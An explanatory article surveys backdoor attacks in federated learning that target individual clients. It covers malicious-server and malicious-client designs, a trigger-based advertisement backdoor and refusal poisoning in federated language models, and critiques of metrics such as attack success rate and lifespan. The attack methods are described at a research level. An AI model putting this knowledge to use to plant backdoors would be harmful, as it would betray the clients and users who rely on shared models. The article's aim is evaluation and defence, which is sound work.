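# Measuring backdoors that target individual clients in federated learning

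## What is a backdoor that targets individual clients?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phones, hospitals or banks. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results from all clients. Google has used the method for next-word prediction on Android, Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri, and other groups have built systems for hospitals' medical records and banks' fraud data (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*).

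A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only on inputs with a particular feature. Most research on backdoors in federated learning is about those that reach every client through the shared model. A client-targeted backdoor is meant to affect one client, or a chosen few, without affecting the others. To measure one, an evaluator has to know whose model to test and whose inputs to use, and both depend on how the backdoor was introduced.

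### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks some of the clients, often a small random fraction, and sends each of them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each chosen client trains its copy on its own data. It then subtracts the parameters it received from the parameters it ended up with and sends the difference, its update, to the server. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model and begins the next round with the result. (McMahan and colleagues had clients return their whole trained models and averaged those, which comes to the same thing.)

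The standard average gives more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta w_t^k$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model in round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of clients chosen for that round, and $\Delta w_t^k$ is the update from client $k$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total over the chosen clients.

Suppose three banks are training a credit model together, and one of its parameters is currently 2.0. Bank A has 1,000 loan records, Bank B has 3,000 and Bank C has 6,000, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. After local training, A's update to the parameter is +1.0, B's is −0.2 and C's is +0.1. The weighted average is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10, so all three banks start the next round from 2.10. Bank A's local training had raised the parameter to 3.0, but averaging reduced A's contribution to a tenth of that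 change. Averaging would shrink a malicious change in the same way, so many attackers who work from the client side enlarge their updates before sending them.

In Google's newest system, phones instead upload encrypted training data, and training runs on the server side inside trusted execution environments, hardware that isolates a program and can prove which program it is running. Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning because their definition is based on clients' control over their data, not on where the computation happens. Most research on backdoors assumes the older design, in which clients send model updates to the server.

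### How clients differ, and what protects them

A phone's data reflect its owner's habits, so no single phone holds a representative sample of the population. Data whose distribution differs from client to client are called non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". In the experiments of *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), for example, fraud rates varied between the participating banks. The jointly trained model beat every bank's own model, partly because it recognised kinds of fraud that a given bank had hardly seen. Researchers often create such differences artificially by dividing the classes among clients according to a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. A small α, such as 0.1, leaves most clients with examples of only a few classes, while a large α spreads the classes evenly.

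One global model may serve some of these clients badly, so a client can instead use a personalised model, which is its own version adapted to its data. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) sort methods for training these models into four families in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*. One family adds a penalty that limits how far local training drifts from the global model. Another lets clients learn from one another's pooled knowledge, a third groups similar clients and trains a model for each group, and a fourth trains a starting point that each client can quickly fine-tune.

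Updates can leak private information. In a model that reads text word by word, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, note that some parameters change only if the user typed a particular word, so an update can expose the user's vocabulary. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If Banks A and B agreed on the number 7, A would send 7.10 instead of its weighted update of 0.10, B would send −7.06 instead of −0.06, and the two would still add up to 0.04. The full protocol masks every pair, uses arithmetic that makes each masked value look random, and copes with clients that drop out halfway. It has a cost for security, since a server that cannot see individual updates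 cannot inspect them for signs of an attack either, a difficulty that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) raised in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*

The sum can still give something away, and so can the finished model. Client-level differential privacy limits how much. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2017) set out to hide whether a client had taken part at all, and so to protect its whole data set at once. The formal definition, as *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2025) states it, compares training with and without one client's entire data. For any set of possible results $O$,

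$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

where $M$ is the randomised training procedure, $D$ and $D'$ are the two collections of data, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\epsilon = 1$ a client's presence can multiply the probability of a result by about 2.7, and at 0.1 by about 1.1, leaving $\delta$ aside. The usual way to get the guarantee is to cap the size of each update and add random noise, at some expense in accuracy.

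### Backdoors, triggers and target classes

Poisoning is any attack on a model during its training. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes several kinds by the attacker's goal. In availability poisoning, the attacker makes the model worse on all inputs, and anyone who monitors ordinary accuracy will usually notice. A backdoor leaves the model working normally until an input contains the trigger, the feature or pattern that activates it. The model then returns the target class, the output the attacker chose in advance. In BadNets, an early demonstration from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and relabeled those images as the target class, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class.

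*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a street-sign detector that reads stop signs correctly unless they have a certain sticker on them, which makes it report a speed limit. The sticker is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target class. In a credit model, the trigger might be an odd combination of entries on the application form, and the target class "approve".

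An attacker therefore needs the model to assign triggered inputs to the target class and still classify ordinary inputs correctly. Because of the second requirement, accuracy on ordinary inputs is nearly useless for detecting the backdoor.

The trigger can be a feature that occurs naturally in the data, rather than something the attacker adds. Sun and colleagues count any attack as a backdoor if it makes the model fail on a chosen sub-task but perform well otherwise. For example, an attack might make the model label some green cars as birds, so that the car's colour is the trigger. This broader usage matters for client-targeted backdoors because a natural feature may occur mainly in one person's data.

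### Three ways a backdoor can fall on particular clients

A malicious server can target one client by sending it a tampered copy of the model. The server sends the model to each client separately, and the basic protocol gives clients no way to check that their copies match. *No More Guessing* (2026), a study of servers that extract clients' private data, assumes that clients load whatever parameters they receive without verifying them. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) describes a server that spies on one user by giving most of the others parameters that nullify their contributions, so that the supposedly anonymous sum contains only the target's update. In *Sniper Backdoor*, by Abad, Paguada and colleagues (2022), the server sends one victim a backdoored model and everyone else a clean one.

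The attacker in this case is the server, or whoever has taken control of it, and only the victim holds the backdoored model. Other clients cannot find the backdoor by testing their own copies. The server could observe its effect but has a reason to conceal it. To find it, the victim would have to try inputs containing a trigger it does not know. Secure aggregation does not help, because it protects the updates that clients send to the server, not the models that the server sends to clients. Clients could compare copies if they had a channel outside the server's control and were all supposed to hold the same model. If the server personalises each client's model, the copies are expected to differ, so a difference does not prove that one contains a backdoor.

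Google's published training programs close part of this gap. Phone owners previously could not verify what ran on the server, and now outsiders can read the program. But the program releases its results to the operator in plain form, and inspecting it does not show what the operator later sends to a given phone.

A backdoor in the shared model can harm some clients more than others. In this kind of attack, the server is honest and the attacker controls a few of the clients, which is the arrangement that most research assumes, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The malicious clients send updates that plant the backdoor in the global model, which every client receives. Lai and colleagues ran such an attack on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided among 3,400 clients, and ranked the honest clients by how well the attack had worked on them. The model assigned the target class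 to 98.49% of triggered test inputs among the top 1% of these clients, compared with 31.60% among the bottom half.

Some of that gap arises because the ranking used the attack's success as one of its two ingredients. A more informative finding is that the worst-hit clients were those whose mix of labels most resembled the attacker's data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity was 0.95 for the top group and 0.85 for the bottom half. Lai and colleagues' explanation is that a client with data like the attacker's produces updates that point in roughly the same direction as the malicious ones, so its own training does little to undo the backdoor.

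The backdoor affects every client's model, but to different degrees. The server can test the global model but does not know the trigger, and it may never see the personalised versions that clients use. Each client can examine only its own version. The attacker knows the trigger and receives the global model through the clients it controls, so it can test the backdoor on that model, but not on an honest client's personalised model.

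The unevenness in this experiment was a by-product, since the attackers wanted to reach as many clients as possible. By a strict definition, their backdoor was therefore not client-targeted, although the distinction might not matter to a client in the top 1%. Lai and colleagues outline a version aimed only at high-value clients for future work.

A backdoor can harm only one person even when everyone holds the same model. Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images from 3,383 people, roughly 100 images each, while malicious clients taught it to read the 7s of certain chosen writers as 1s. The attack did not require the model to misread anyone else's 7s. The chosen person's handwriting served as the trigger, so no patch or sticker was needed. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s, so ordinary training worked against the backdoor. Attacks that targeted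 more writers at once were harder to carry out.

The attacker again controls some clients, though a malicious server could do the same thing. Every client receives the affected model, but it behaves badly only on the targeted person's inputs. That person or whoever processes those inputs could notice, while clients with other data will see a model that works. The targeted person doesn't have to be a client. In a fraud model that several banks train together, for example, the trigger could be the details of one customer's account, and the bank handling that account would be the only participant able to notice anything odd.

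### Planted by one client, or aimed at one

Papers use "single client" to mean either the attacker's client or the victim. The subtitle of *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoor attacks "from a single client", which the attacker controls. That client takes part in about five of fifty rounds, and the backdoor still works on 70 to 100% of triggered inputs in most of the tests. The backdoor is in the global model, so it reaches every client. In *Sniper Backdoor*, whose subtitle includes "single client targeted", the single client is the victim and the attacker runs the server.

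The word "targeted" is no more reliable. Abad and colleagues also use it for an attack meant to produce a particular wrong label, Sun and colleagues use it for an attack on a particular sub-task, and NIST uses it for poisoning that changes the prediction on a few selected samples. None of these meanings implies that the attacker has picked out a client. Because a paper's title can mislead, it is safer to check which parties the attacker controls and whose predictions go wrong.

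### Why an attacker might want only one victim

Abad and colleagues give the example of competing banks that train a credit-score model together. The attacker wants to harm one bank and is friendly or indifferent towards the others. This setting is realistic. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026), a review, describes research on shared credit scoring for small and medium-sized banks and a joint project by Google Cloud and SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, to fight fraud in cross-border payments.

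Suppose an attacker wants Bank B, one of the three banks from before, to approve any application with a certain unusual combination of employer and loan amount. People who know the combination borrow from Bank B and do not repay. If the backdoor were in the shared model, Banks A and C would make the same bad loans, so Bank A would harm its own lending if it were the attacker. An ordinary client cannot send another client a special copy of the model. To target only Bank B, Bank A would therefore need the server's cooperation or a trigger that appears only among B's applicants, such as the code of one of B's branches.

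The other reason to target a single client is secrecy. If three banks saw the same strange pattern of defaults, they could discuss it and start to suspect the model they share. If only Bank B sees it, the obvious explanation is that Bank B is bad at choosing borrowers.

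## How have backdoors been aimed at one client, and what was measured?

*Sniper Backdoor*, which Abad and colleagues presented at the SaTML security conference in 2023, was the first study to try to backdoor one client and leave the rest untouched. Part of the motivation was a weakness in existing defences. Abad and colleagues note in their slides that some defences are designed on the assumption that a backdoor reaches every client. The network therefore rejects a model only if more than half of the clients find it compromised, so a single victim would be outvoted.

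The attacker is the server. The clients do not trust it, so they upload their models anonymously, and the server has to work out which upload comes from its target. It stores the uploads, simulates the whole network with imitation data, and uses the simulation to train a second model to detect whether two uploads come from the same client. Shortly before training ends, the server sends the target an altered model.

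This attack would be easier in many real systems, where clients are not anonymous to the server. A server that coordinates three banks, for example, can identify Bank B's connection and skip re-identification. Secure aggregation would hide the separate uploads used for re-identification, but this server would not need them.

### What *Sniper Backdoor* measured

The experiments used four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photos of clothing (F-MNIST), handwritten letters (EMNIST) and colour photos in 100 classes (CIFAR-100). The backdoor worked on one source class at a time. For example, the model would classify a 0 with a small patch in the corner as a 9, but the patch was not supposed to change how it classified other digits.

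Abad and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images, how much of that accuracy was lost to the attack, and accuracy on clean images of the source class. They included source-class accuracy because a poorly executed attack can make the model misclassify clean source images, such as an ordinary 0. They also measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

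| Images | Clients | Accuracy before the attack, IID / non-IID | Re-identification accuracy, IID / non-IID | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 99% / 95% | 97% / 80% | 99% |
| F-MNIST | 5 | 80% / 78% | 80% / 78% | 94% |
| EMNIST | 13 | 88% / 80% | 90% / 88% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 76% / 65% | 85% / 89% | 84% |

On the first three datasets, the backdoor barely reduced clean accuracy. ASR was lower on CIFAR-100, but that experiment also used a different kind of trigger, one that varies from image to image, so either the harder images or the trigger could explain the drop.

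The 99% in the paper's abstract is the best result for the backdoor, while re-identification peaked at 97%. Re-identification was less accurate with IID data on CIFAR-100 but more accurate with it on the other three datasets. These results don't fit Abad and colleagues' comment that re-identification suffers slightly when data are IID because the clients' models are then more alike.

These percentages also describe only the model that compares uploads. The server has to follow a client from round to round, and mistakes can accumulate. If each match were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, five matches in a row would all be right about a third of the time. The results do not include how often the altered model reached the intended client, so the ASR is best read as the success rate once the server has found its target.

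Abad and colleagues tried two defences that do not need an honest server. Neural Cleanse, a tool that searches a model for triggers, never identified the target class, and smoothing the model with random noise lowered the ASR by less than 1%. They ruled out most defences designed for federated learning without testing them, because those defences run on the server, which is the attacker.

### Did the other clients escape?

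The four measures do not include the ASR on the other clients. The claim that the attack spares them is inferred from the set-up, in which the server sends them a model that nobody trained on the trigger. Their ASR should be about as low as the rate at which a clean model mistakes a 0 for a 9. This is reasonable, but it depends on the server identifying the right client and on the backdoor not spreading to the others.

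The second condition could fail because the server sends the altered model before training ends, and the victim trains on it and uploads the result. Clients in this study upload whole models, so if the server averages the five equally, a fifth of the alteration enters the next global model unless the server discards the victim's upload. If clients uploaded only their changes, the alteration would mostly cancel out, because the victim would subtract the parameters it received. Measuring the ASR on the other four clients a few rounds later would have shown whether the backdoor had spread to them.

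The test images covered every class, including some the victim might never see. In the non-IID runs, the clients held separate classes, so an even split of ten digits among five clients would give each client two. A backdoor that affects 0s poses little risk to a victim that handles only 3s and 4s, but the ASR in the table still measures how the victim's model would respond to 0s.

Networks of 5 to 13 clients are also very small. Telling 13 clients apart is a different problem from telling thousands of phones apart, and Abad and colleagues call for tests with more clients and larger models. They also say the attack takes a lot of time and computing power. They end their slides by asking whether a malicious client, rather than the server, could target one other client.

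### Malicious users who target another user

*Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* (Arazzi, Nocera et al., 2023) partly answers this question with an attack on a recommender system that predicts how a person will rate products or films. Each client is one user. The model represents every user and every item as a list of numbers, called an embedding. It predicts a rating by multiplying the user's list and the item's list entry by entry and adding up the results.

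Each client in this system hides which items its user has rated by mixing in some items borrowed from its neighbours, with ratings predicted by the model. Malicious clients exploit this privacy measure by all mixing in the same chosen items, with false ratings tied to the target user's embedding, so that the model learns to predict those ratings for that user. The combination of this user and these items acts as the trigger, so the attack needs no patch or odd phrase. One writer's handwriting played a similar role in the digit experiment by Sun and colleagues.

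For each of three data sets, Arazzi and colleagues picked one target user at random and ten items that the user had not rated. Ratings are numbers, not classes, so an ordinary ASR does not fit. They defined a Favorable Case Rate (FCR) instead, the share of target items whose predicted rating comes close enough to the one the attacker wants:

$$\mathrm{FCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|\hat{R}_{j} - R^{*}_{j}| < \mathrm{SEE}\,\big]$$

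Here $N$ is the number of target items, $\hat{R}_j$ is the rating the model predicts for item $j$ and $R^{*}_j$ is the attacker's chosen rating. The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. SEE, the standard error of the estimate, is the model's typical error on ordinary items. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out the absolute value, without which any prediction far below the chosen rating would count as a success.)

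The FCR was 80% on Filmtrust, a set of film ratings, and 100% on Ciao and Epinions, two sets of product ratings. The abstract's figure of 93% is the mean of these three results. Each data set's FCR was the same under Krum, Trimmed Mean, FoolsGold and FLAME, four defences in which the server filters or reweights suspicious updates. Without an attack, the FCR was 20% on Filmtrust and Ciao and 30% on Epinions. With ten items and one user per data set, the difference between 80% and 100% is two items. Arazzi and colleagues made 30% of clients malicious in their companion experiments on ruining the model for everyone, but they give no separate share for the backdoor.

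The FCR also counts predictions far from the attacker's target as successes when the model is inaccurate. On Ciao, where ratings go up to 5, the root-mean-square error was about 2.2, and with this much data the SEE is nearly the same. If the attacker wanted a 5, a prediction of 2.9 would count as a success.

In a second, stricter experiment, Arazzi and colleagues took the ten items that the model rated lowest for the target user and tried to push them above a recommendation threshold, which they varied from 50% to 90% of the maximum rating. The attack succeeded at every threshold on Ciao and Epinions, but on Filmtrust its success rate fell to 30% at the highest threshold. The pattern was the same when they tried to force the user's ten best items off the recommendation list. They attribute the Filmtrust result to the dataset having far fewer items, so that honest clients handle each one more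 often and partly overwrite the false ratings.

The attack may also have changed other users' predictions, because every user's predictions draw on the same item embeddings. Suppose the target's embedding is (2, 1) and another user's is (2, 0.5). An item at (0.5, 0) gets a predicted rating of 1 from both. If the attack moves the item to (2, 1), the target's predicted rating rises to 5 and the other user's to 4.5. The average error on ordinary items barely changed in any of these tests, but an average over the whole catalogue would hardly change even if other users were affected, since the ten target items make up only about one in 10,000 of the items on Ciao. Arazzi and colleagues measured the FCR only for the target, so how selective the attack was is unknown.

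### An attack measured on both groups

In *Spattack*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2025) did measure how their attack affected users outside the targeted group. The attack promotes an item to a subgroup of users (for example, a health supplement to older people) and tries to keep it out of everyone else's recommendations. The attacker controls a few clients and defines the subgroup as users who have interacted with every item on a list the attacker has chosen. Like the rating attack, this one adds no trigger to the input.

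Yan and colleagues' main measure is the exposure ratio, ER@K, which they calculated separately for target and non-target users. It is the share of users who find the promoted item in their top K recommendations, counting only those who have not already interacted with it. Only 0.1% of users were malicious in the larger film data set, ML-1M, and 0.2% in the other two data sets.

| Data set | Top 5: target users | Top 5: other users | Top 10: target users | Top 10: other users |
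|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-100K (films) | 100% | 6.31% | 100% | 38.40% |
| ML-1M (films) | 100% | 3.82% | 100% | 12.28% |
| Steam (games) | 100% | 6.28% | 100% | 57.72% |

More than half of the non-target Steam users see the promoted item in their top ten recommendations, although the attack looks precise when only the top five are counted. The item had evidently risen in their rankings too, to just below the top five. The results for the target are 100% throughout, so reporting only those would have hidden the effect on other users.

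Yan and colleagues also combine the two groups into one score:

$$\gamma\text{-GER@}K = \gamma\,\mathrm{ER@}K(U^t) + (1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\mathrm{ER@}K(U^n)\big)$$

where $U^t$ is the target group, $U^n$ is everyone else and $\gamma$ sets how much each group counts. They used 0.5. At that setting an attack that reaches nobody scores 50%, and so does one that reaches every user. Both kinds appear among the older attacks they tested for comparison. On Steam with a list of ten, one older attack scored 86.48%, against 71.14% for Spattack, because it reached only 77% of the target group but just 4% of the others. Whether that makes it the better attack depends on how much the attacker minds being noticed, so the two separate numbers are more informative than the score.

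Even the separate numbers are group averages, so they do not show whether the spillover affects users evenly or falls on a few. Lai and colleagues examined clients individually, but they had not chosen their victims in advance. With 0.5% of clients malicious, their attack had a success rate above 70% on 15% of honest clients.

### Chosen clients whose data are the target

Two more recent attacks single out a client to learn about its data. In *Poison to Detect*, El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025) studied a server that sends most clients a model averaged from everyone's updates, but sends a chosen client a model built only from its own. That client is in effect training alone without knowing it, and its model starts to memorise its data.

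They measured the harm with membership inference, an attack that infers whether a given record was in a client's training data. The score was the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen outside one, so 0.5 is chance. With a dishonest server instead of an honest one, the AUC against the victim rose from 0.511 to 0.701 on MNIST, from 0.504 to 0.655 on satellite images and from 0.751 to 0.969 on images of tissue. *Sniper Backdoor* lacks this honest-server control. However, this attack targets a client without being a backdoor, because the model has no trigger or target class.

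Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, use the word "backdoor" differently, for an attack that steals training data. A malicious server tampers with an adapter, a small add-on that clients train while the rest of a language model stays fixed. The adapter then stores a target client's training texts in a form the server can read back, even under secure aggregation. Across four language models, including Llama 3.2, the server recovered between 59% and 79% of the texts used in training. This percentage measures leakage and can't be compared with an ASR, because the attack doesn't make the model misbehave on chosen inputs.

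### Language models, and cases outside the laboratory

Searches found no study that plants a triggered backdoor in one chosen client's language model. *FedGraph* (2026) describes backdoors in federated fine-tuning as underexplored in general, and most published attacks spread to all clients. In the attack described in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (2025), the server sends the compromised model to all clients without detecting the compromise. The attack in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) makes a model refuse requests about chosen topics or kinds of people, so it targets users by what they ask, not by which client they use.

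The nearest case is the attack in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which a malicious server makes a question-answering model insert an advertisement, such as one for a particular clinic, whenever a trigger phrase appears. The attack success rate (ASR) was nearly 100%. The server adds the backdoor after the last round of training, just before it distributes the finished model, and in the experiments every client received it. Zhu and colleagues did not test sending the altered model to only one client, which would apply the *Sniper Backdoor* arrangement to a language model.

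One of their preliminary tests shows why a high ASR is not enough to judge such an attack. When the server trained the backdoor on artificial questions and answers, the ASR was 93%, but an AI grader's score for the model's ordinary answers fell from 7.69 out of 10 to 4.67. When it used data like the clients' own, the ASR was 95% and the score was 7.47. Users would have been much more likely to notice something wrong in the first case.

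Searches also found no documented case of a client-targeted backdoor outside research experiments. Arazzi and colleagues built the recommender they call "real-life" themselves, using the same public data. Yan and colleagues give real examples of selective persuasion, such as Cambridge Analytica's targeting of swing voters through Facebook, but none involve federated learning. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a backdoor confined to one client is hard to notice.

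## What do the usual measures record, and why do they miss a backdoor confined to a few clients?

Most studies of backdoors in federated learning report the attack success rate and the main-task accuracy of the global model. This is adequate when the attacker wants to reach everyone, because every client then uses the model that the evaluator tests. If a backdoor affects only one client in a thousand, both measures can remain almost unchanged.

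### Success on triggered inputs, accuracy on the rest

In symbols, the attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|}\sum_{x \in \tilde{D}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) = \tau\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\tilde{D}$ is the set of triggered test inputs and $\tau$ is the target class. The bracket equals 1 if the model returns the target class and 0 otherwise. If the model classifies 870 of 1,000 stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs, the ASR is 87%. Nguyen and colleagues note that some papers call the ASR backdoor task accuracy.

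Main-task accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) = y\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of ordinary test inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$.

Neither formula specifies which model to test or which inputs to use. Suppose a test set has ten equally common classes and the evaluator adds the trigger to every image, including those already in the target class. A perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10%, because it would correctly put a tenth of the images in that class. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which concerns models that flag anomalous videos, avoids this problem by counting only triggered anomalous videos that the model classifies as normal.

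### Following a backdoor over time

The global model changes in every round, and the ASR changes with it. Malicious clients strengthen the backdoor when the server happens to pick them, and honest clients' updates wear it away. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, therefore use three measures that cover many rounds. In their main experiments, the attack starts once the global model has stopped improving and lasts 300 rounds. Training then continues for another 300 rounds without it. If $a_t$ is the ASR in round $t$, counted from the start of the attack, the measures are

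$$\mathrm{ASR}_{30} = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{t=271}^{300} a_t, \qquad \text{h-ASR} = \max_t a_t, \qquad \text{lifespan} = \#\{t > 300 : a_t > 0.5\}$$

One measure is the mean attack success rate (ASR) over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and another is the highest ASR in any round. A third, lifespan, is the number of rounds after the attack in which the ASR is above 50%.

Lifespan depends heavily on that threshold. One attack, which uses rare images as its trigger, had a late-round mean of 46.6% under plain averaging but a lifespan of 0. Lifespan is also limited by how long training continues after the attack. Training stopped 300 rounds after the attack did, so the longest lifespans in the results, 299 rounds, show only that the backdoor lasted until training ended.

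*STAIN-FL* uses five thresholds, from 50% down to 20%, and separately counts the rounds until the ASR stops fluctuating. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2024) uses no threshold and reports the ASR a fixed number of rounds after the attack, such as 120.

Papers also define "highest ASR" differently. *FedBAP* (2025) takes both the mean and the highest value from the last 20 of 200 rounds. A backdoor that worked perfectly in round 150 but had vanished by round 180 would have a peak of 100% by BackFed's definition and close to 0% by FedBAP's.

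Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that researchers rely too much on the ASR in the final round, which may be unusually high or low. They propose the mean and the spread over the last 10% of rounds:

$$\mathrm{BSA} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} a_t, \qquad \mathrm{BSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\big(a_t - \mathrm{BSA}\big)^2}$$

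where $R$ is the set of those final rounds. BSA stands for backdoor specificity accuracy. BSV stands for backdoor specificity variance, although the square root makes it a standard deviation. A backdoor with a steady ASR of 50% and one that alternates between 0% and 100% both have a BSA of 50%, but their BSVs are 0 and 50 points. (The printed formulas sum over one more round than they divide by, so a constant ASR of 100% over 500 rounds would give a BSA of 102%.)

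Chen and colleagues used these measures to compare the idealised conditions of many earlier studies with more realistic ones. The realistic simulations had 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious. The server picked ten clients at random each round, the clients had different data and devices, and some lost their connection. With this random selection, a given malicious client has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five consecutive rounds, yet some published attacks assume that it can.

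Several attacks had a BSA near 100% on many datasets under idealised conditions, but under realistic conditions the results depended much more on the attack and the data. For example, an attack that uses rare inputs as its trigger still worked consistently on hospital discharge records, while three others did much worse. On shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several malicious clients reached a high BSA at one share of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy collapsed at that share, which anyone running the system would have noticed. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how well a backdoor works, how consistently it works and how much it reduces main-task accuracy.

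Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*. They studied a setting in which organisations hold different facts about the same people, and found that attacks with nearly perfect published success rates achieved very little on realistic data.

### One defence, three verdicts

BackFed's results show how much the choice of measure matters. In the experiments below, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious and tried to make the global model misclassify any CIFAR-10 photo with a fixed patch on it. The server combined the clients' updates differently in each experiment.

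| How the server combines updates | Mean ASR, last 30 attack rounds | Highest ASR | Lifespan (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Norm clipping: limits the size of each update | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 |
| Median: takes the middle value for each parameter | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 |
| Trimmed mean: drops extreme values, then averages | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 |
| FoolsGold: gives less weight to updates that resemble one another | 86.5% | 99.6% | 30 |
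| Krum: keeps the update closest to the others | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 |
| RobustLR: reverses changes on which too few clients agree | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 |

RobustLR is the second-best defence in the table when ranked by late-round mean, but the worst when ranked by highest ASR, because the backdoor worked on every triggered image in at least one round. Ranking by lifespan gives a third order, in which the median looks far better than the plain average, although the backdoor was about equally successful under both in the last rounds of the attack.

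RobustLR has a lifespan of 97 rounds despite a late-round mean ASR of 11.3%, so the ASR must have risen again, either in the last few rounds of the attack or after it. Three rounds at 100% and 27 at about 1.4% would average 11.3%, so a backdoor can work perfectly in a few rounds even when the mean is low. A client that kept using the model from one of those rounds would have a fully working backdoor.

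The timing of the attack can also reverse which defense appears to work better. In another test, all the malicious clients took part in a single round and enlarged their updates. The ASR fell from 82.6% to 0.8% under the trimmed mean but rose from 5.1% to 75.8% under Krum. Dao and colleagues explain that enlarged updates stand out, which helps the trimmed mean discard them, but also resemble one another, so Krum can wrongly treat them as the consensus.

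The type of trigger also mattered. Under plain averaging, the late-round ASR on CIFAR-10 ranged from 37.8% for a trigger split among several clients to 100% for IBA, an attack that produces its triggers with a trained generator. On FEMNIST's handwritten characters, the split trigger achieved only 0.2%. In the paper that introduced it, the split trigger was stronger than a single fixed patch, but the server was assumed to pick all the attackers in the same round. When Dao and colleagues let the server choose at random, the fixed patch did better.

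They also found errors in published code that distort the ASR. Most implementations add the trigger after preprocessing the image, although a real attacker would have to add it before. The code for A3FL, which also optimises its trigger, allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. The code for another attack, Neurotoxin, used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it.

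### What would a clean model have done?

Some triggers work on a model that nobody has poisoned. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers like IBA's had an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning, because the triggers had come to resemble natural features of the target class. If the ASR then rises from 60% to 100%, the poisoning accounts for only about 40 points of it.

*G²uardFL* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which presents a defence that groups similar clients to find the malicious ones, reports such a baseline for each task. In one task, the attacker wants the model to rate positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. A model trained without any attack already did this 19.8% of the time. With both the attack and the defence in place, the figure was 7.9%, lower than the clean model's. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the ASR from 96.2% to 10.6%,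 which would look like only a partial success without the clean model's rate of 9.9% for comparison.

Another baseline is how often the poisoned model produces the attacker's output on inputs without the trigger. *FedGraph* reports this rate alongside the ASR for language models. Under plain averaging, a BadNets backdoor had an ASR of 13%, 15% and 73% with one, two and three malicious clients, and the rate without the trigger was 0% each time. These results do not rule out that the trigger would also have worked on a clean model, so an evaluator needs to test that too before attributing the behaviour to a backdoor.

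For a client-targeted backdoor, the baseline should also come from the victim's own data. A clean model may confuse two digits far more often in one person's handwriting than in another's, and an average baseline would make the first person look attacked.

### A single score for two goals

A defence has to lower the ASR without ruining the model. Yu and colleagues combine the two goals in a defence score:

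$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{ACC}\,(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{\mathrm{ACC} + (1-\mathrm{ASR})}$$

One score is the harmonic mean of main-task accuracy and the share of triggered inputs on which the attack fails, so it is low if either is low. On CIFAR-10, one defence had an accuracy of 73.05% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.61%, so it scored 80.4%.

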